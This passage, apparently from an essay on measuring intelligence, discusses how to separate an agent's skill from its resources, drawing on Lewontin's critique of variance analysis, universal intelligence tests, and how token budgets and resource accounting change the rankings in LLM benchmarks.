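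The size of the task can also reverse a ranking. With 2.2 million entries, A and B both need at most 22 units of time. B's longest search is shorter than A's in any smaller directory and longer in any larger one. With a billion entries, A needs at most 30 units and B may need 10,000. Even then, B is more likely to have found the name after 10 units, because it has read a million entries and A could have found only 1,023 of the names. A overtakes B between 21 and 22 units, so A doesn't dominate B on the larger directory either.

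### Exchanging the resources

The swap test runs each agent's method on the other agent's resources. It follows from Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence is the cleverness of an agent's source code and power is the resources available to it. If that is right, we should be able to compare two programs by running both of them on both machines. For A and B, assuming that B's equipment can jump around the list, the longest searches of 1,000,000 entries would be:

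| Method | At A's speed | At B's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the list | 20 units | 0.0002 units |
| Reading from the top | 1,000,000 units | 10 units |

Halving is better at both speeds, so A has the better method for this task. Halving cuts search time by a factor of 50,000 at either speed, and B's speed cuts it by a factor of 100,000 with either method, so B finishes in half the time A takes. Each advantage has a fixed size only when we measure it as a ratio. If we count units of time saved, B's speed saves about 20 units when the agent halves the list and 999,990 when it reads from the top.

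Other agents don't allow even this much. Suppose agents E and F take the same test with a small budget and then with a large one:

| Agent | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 70 |
| F | 40 | 90 |

If E has the small budget and F the large one, F wins 90 to 60. If they swap budgets, E wins 70 to 40. Giving both the same budget doesn't settle which agent is better, because E wins by 20 points when both have the small budget and F wins by 20 when both have the large one.

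One way to find out how much of F's original 30-point lead came from skill is to start with E's score of 60 and change the budget and the method one at a time. Giving E the large budget adds 10 points, and then replacing E's method with F's adds 20, so skill seems to account for two-thirds of the lead. But if we change the method first, the score drops 20 points, to 40, and the larger budget then adds 50. On this calculation, F's method was a handicap. Averaging the two calculations gives skill no share of the lead, which would be a strange way to describe two methods whose scores differ by 20 points at either budget.

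### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin made the same argument about heredity and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

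Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing the variation in height across a population instead of the height of one person. Their method, analysis of variance, compares averages. For E and F, it would attribute 69% of the variation in the four scores to the budget, 31% to the combination of agent and budget, and none to the choice of agent, because both agents average 65.

Lewontin objected that such figures depend on which environments are sampled. He recommended studying the norm of reaction, which shows the trait a genotype produces in each environment, much as a performance curve shows an agent's score at each budget. In one of his diagrams, the lines for two genotypes both rise, cross and have the same average, as the scores of E and F do. He concluded that the diagram gives no basis for ranking one genotype above the other, although one would look consistently better in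 a population living mostly in cooler places. Likewise, if nine tests in ten use the small budget, E averages 61 and F 45, but if nine in ten use the large budget, E averages 69 and F 85.

Lewontin made an exception for cases where the effects of genes and environment simply add up. Each then makes the same difference whatever the other is, so we can separate their effects. For example, if F had scored 80 on the smaller budget and 90 on the larger, its method would add 20 points at either budget, and the larger budget would add 10 points for either agent. F's 30-point lead would then divide into 20 points for skill and 10 for resources. Lewontin warned against assuming without evidence that effects add up, and his data from plants and fruit flies showed many lines that crossed.

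Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts Lewontin's criticism of the statistics but thinks we can still assign shares of responsibility if we say what we are comparing. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the result with the cause and the result with a stated alternative, with everything else the same. By this definition, the strength of F's method compared with E's is 20 points if both have the large budget and minus 20 if both have the small one. Both figures are correct, but neither is the share due to skill in general.

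Northcott's definition is more useful than a single share for deciding what to improve. If E's owner has the small budget and can make only one change, more resources would add 10 points, while switching to F's method would lower the score by 20. If the owner can make both changes, together they would add 30 points. Knowing that skill explains none of the variation would not help with either decision.

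### When agents cannot exchange resources

A swap requires each method to run on the other agent's equipment. This isn't possible for A and C, because no program can halve a list on a tape that moves only forwards. The problem is worse for a person and a computer. Nobody can copy a person's way of thinking onto a processor, and we don't know what we would have to copy, since the same connections in a brain may hold both its methods and its memories. A person could follow AlphaZero's instructions on paper, but far too slowly to play a game.

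Lewontin pointed out a similar obstacle in human genetics. Plant breeders can grow copies of one plant in several soils, but nobody can raise the same person in several environments, so the norms of reaction for complex human traits are unknown.

Testers have to rely on partial substitutes. They can match particular constraints, as Firestone recommends, or allow both agents the same notes and calculator. They can also vary each agent's budget on its own equipment. Suppose a person scores 50 after one minute, 65 after ten and 80 after an hour, while a program scores 70, 72 and 73. The program is better when time is short, and the person gains more from extra time. This comparison doesn't require moving anything from one agent to the other. But it doesn't show how the person's method would do at the program's speed, so the scores still reflect both skill and equipment.

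### Tests for agents of any speed

An examiner who varies the time allowed still has to choose a first time limit, and a person and a program can do very different amounts of work in a minute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that requires no advance knowledge of an agent's speed or ability. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent earns rewards in a series of unfamiliar environments. But rewards range from −1 to 1, and random actions average 0 in the long run, so an agent gains nothing by acting quickly at random.

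The first environment is as simple as possible and lasts one microsecond. Each later environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. After each environment, the test adjusts the complexity level in proportion to the agent's average reward. An agent that averages 0.5 at level 4 moves up to level 5, and one that averages −0.5 drops to level 3. The examiner can stop at any time, and the score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

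Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to handle agents that act at random until they get lucky and then stop. Their rule counts fewer of an agent's actions the longer it has been idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first 2 seconds of a 10-second environment and then stops, only the first two moves count.

This test includes speed in the score and penalises slow agents heavily. Suppose a person needs at least a second to act. The first 35 environments take only about 3 seconds in total, and each is too short for the person to act, so the person scores 0 in all of them. If the person averages 0.5 from then on, the overall score is 0.15 after 21 minutes and 0.18 after 2.7 hours. A program that averages 0.5 from the beginning scores 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but the penalty shrinks extremely slowly because each environment is longer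 than the one before. After about a year, the person would still score only 0.27. Starting with longer environments would remove most of the penalty, and they allow this when the examiner knows something about the agent.

Their other remedy is to run the timed test first and then a second version that counts moves and ignores time. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent, while one that does badly on both is probably not held back by its speed. The pair of tests works like half of a swap, because it shows what a slow agent could do if time didn't matter.

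The untimed version doesn't distinguish a slow, careful thinker from an agent that tries every possibility between moves. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that ignoring time would make intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, because exhaustive search would then be acceptable. To separate the two kinds of agent, we would also need to count the computation between moves, which is hard to measure in a person.

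### Capability and generality

Later work uses the difficulty of tasks to separate two things that a total score combines. Capability is how far an agent's successes extend up the scale of difficulty, and generality is how consistently it solves the tasks below that level. Difficulty can reflect the resources that a solution is likely to need, such as the number of items to hold in memory. We plot the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty, and capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, counting every level of difficulty equally, then

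spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three agents each have a capability of 5:

| Tasks the agent solves | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 2.5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only tasks above difficulty 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three agents would get the same score on a test with equal numbers of questions at each difficulty level. But only the first is predictable, in that we can tell from a task's difficulty whether the agent will solve it.

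The researchers applied the measure to 48 people and 12 programs that completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for simple arithmetic patterns had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed at easy ones with a different kind of pattern. The machines were more general than the people when the researchers analysed results from another kind of test, which uses interactive environments. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) had used this kind of test in *Comparing humans and AI agents* to compare people with a program that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning which actions bring rewards.

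If easy tasks take fewer resources and all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding, an agent with limited resources will succeed most often by solving the easy ones first. High generality can therefore be a sign that an agent uses its resources well, but it doesn't isolate skill. If extra memory lets the first agent in the table solve everything up to difficulty 8, its capability rises to 8 and its generality stays unlimited, although its method is the same.

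The results also depend on how we measure difficulty. In one comparison of 419 programs that classify flowers, a neural network had the highest capability when a flower's difficulty was measured by how many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to another species. A much simpler statistical method came first when difficulty was measured by how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower.

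### Language models at several budgets

Companies often publish one score for each AI model on each benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, showed how much these scores can depend on the token budget. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted tasks from five benchmarks, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. That is 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance for many benchmarks.

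Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, it learned whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five it learned nothing. It could keep submitting new answers in either case, and it replaced the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary when it was running out of space. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the usual budget:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
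|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so it amounts to less than a problem and a half.

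Newer models usually did better with large budgets and tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens. This looks more like dominance than like the crossing curves of E and F. But a test with a small budget can make a newer model's lead look smaller than it is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis.

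Two models with the same budget can also divide it differently. At the largest budget for Humanity's Last Exam, a single long attempt solved 41.7% of the questions on average. When ten shorter attempts shared the same number of tokens, at least one was right for 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. Because only one of the ten attempts has to be right, the ten-attempt figures apply only if someone can recognise the right answer.

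McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to report performance over a range of budgets, describe the rules for feedback and repeated attempts, and compare successive models at the same budgets. This is good advice, but models that use the same number of tokens don't always use the same amount of computation, because a large model usually does more arithmetic per token than a small one. A ranking based on equal token budgets could therefore change if the models were given equal energy or money instead.

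### Keeping resources separate

A proposal from November 2026 records several resources at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, wanted to know whether teams of AI agents that exchange messages do better than one model working alone. Researchers often compare a team with a single answer from one model, but the team also produces far more text. PACE therefore records six resources:

- tokens used for reasoning
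- total tokens
- money
- waiting time
- the number of independent attempts
- the number of times the system uses outside tools

Researchers compare agents' resources one at a time and never add them up, because units such as seconds and dollars have no natural exchange rate. For each resource, they also state whether they controlled it, roughly matched it, only measured it or left it out.

Few systems can match on all six resources, so PACE compares a pair of results by dominance, which doesn't require exact equality. Researchers choose which resources to match before seeing any results. If a single model does at least as well as the team while using no more of any of those resources, the team's messages have not produced an advantage. Researchers can credit the team with an advantage over a particular competitor only if that competitor used at least as much of each resource and still did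 worse. Any other result leaves the question open.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported results for a model that could combine several attempts. In 53 of them, the team did no better than that model. In one of the studies, averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used only the answers the five agents gave before debating, so it can't have needed more resources than the debate.

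The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points thus combines a gain of 7.6 from having five answers with a loss of 3.1 from discussing them, allowing for rounding. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this division an accounting identity that doesn't establish causes. Lewontin would probably have agreed, since the figures depend on which intermediate competitor we compare with the single answer and the debate.

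PACE suits comparisons between different ways of using the same model. It has no entry for the data and computation used in training, and would need one to compare models that were trained differently.

### What a measure would have to record

A ranking of agents with different resources can change with any of six things, so a measure would have to record all of them. One is the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. If we don't record it, we may credit the agent for work that something else did. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the ARC games with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, so its score could mislead someone who didn't know whether the adapter counted as part of the agent.

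The measure also has to list the tasks, their sizes and how much each one counts. Otherwise, people will mistake a narrow advantage for a general one. For example, A's longest search is shorter than B's in a large sorted directory, but not in a small or shuffled one.

Each resource needs its own entry. A single total hides how the resources were weighted against each other, and an agent may seem efficient because it uses a lot of something that nobody counted. The ARC games, for example, count an agent's actions but not the computation between them. An entry marked "unknown" is better than none, because readers then know that the agents may have differed in that respect.

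Scoring agents at several budgets shows whether their ranking changes with budget. Someone who saw only the small-budget scores of E and F would choose E for a large-budget job, where E scores 20 points lower than F. The budgets should cover the range people expect to use, and evaluators should record how each agent could divide its budget among attempts.

If the record omits prior learning, we may mistake the results of that learning for quick thinking. Wang recommends measuring how fast an agent's score rises with experience, as well as its score at one moment. Among people, he argues, the two are roughly correlated because people start with similar innate abilities. A program can have a high score and no ability to learn, so we can infer little from its score alone about how it would handle something new. The record should therefore include what each agent knew at the start and, where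 possible, how much data and computation it used to acquire that knowledge.

Finally, the measure needs some evidence about how an agent finds its answers, or we may expect a success to carry over to cases where it won't. D looks up each name's position in an index, so it beats A on the directory that the index covers but has no method for any other. An examiner can get this evidence without inspecting the agent's inner workings, by replacing the directory with a new one and counting how many looks D needs.
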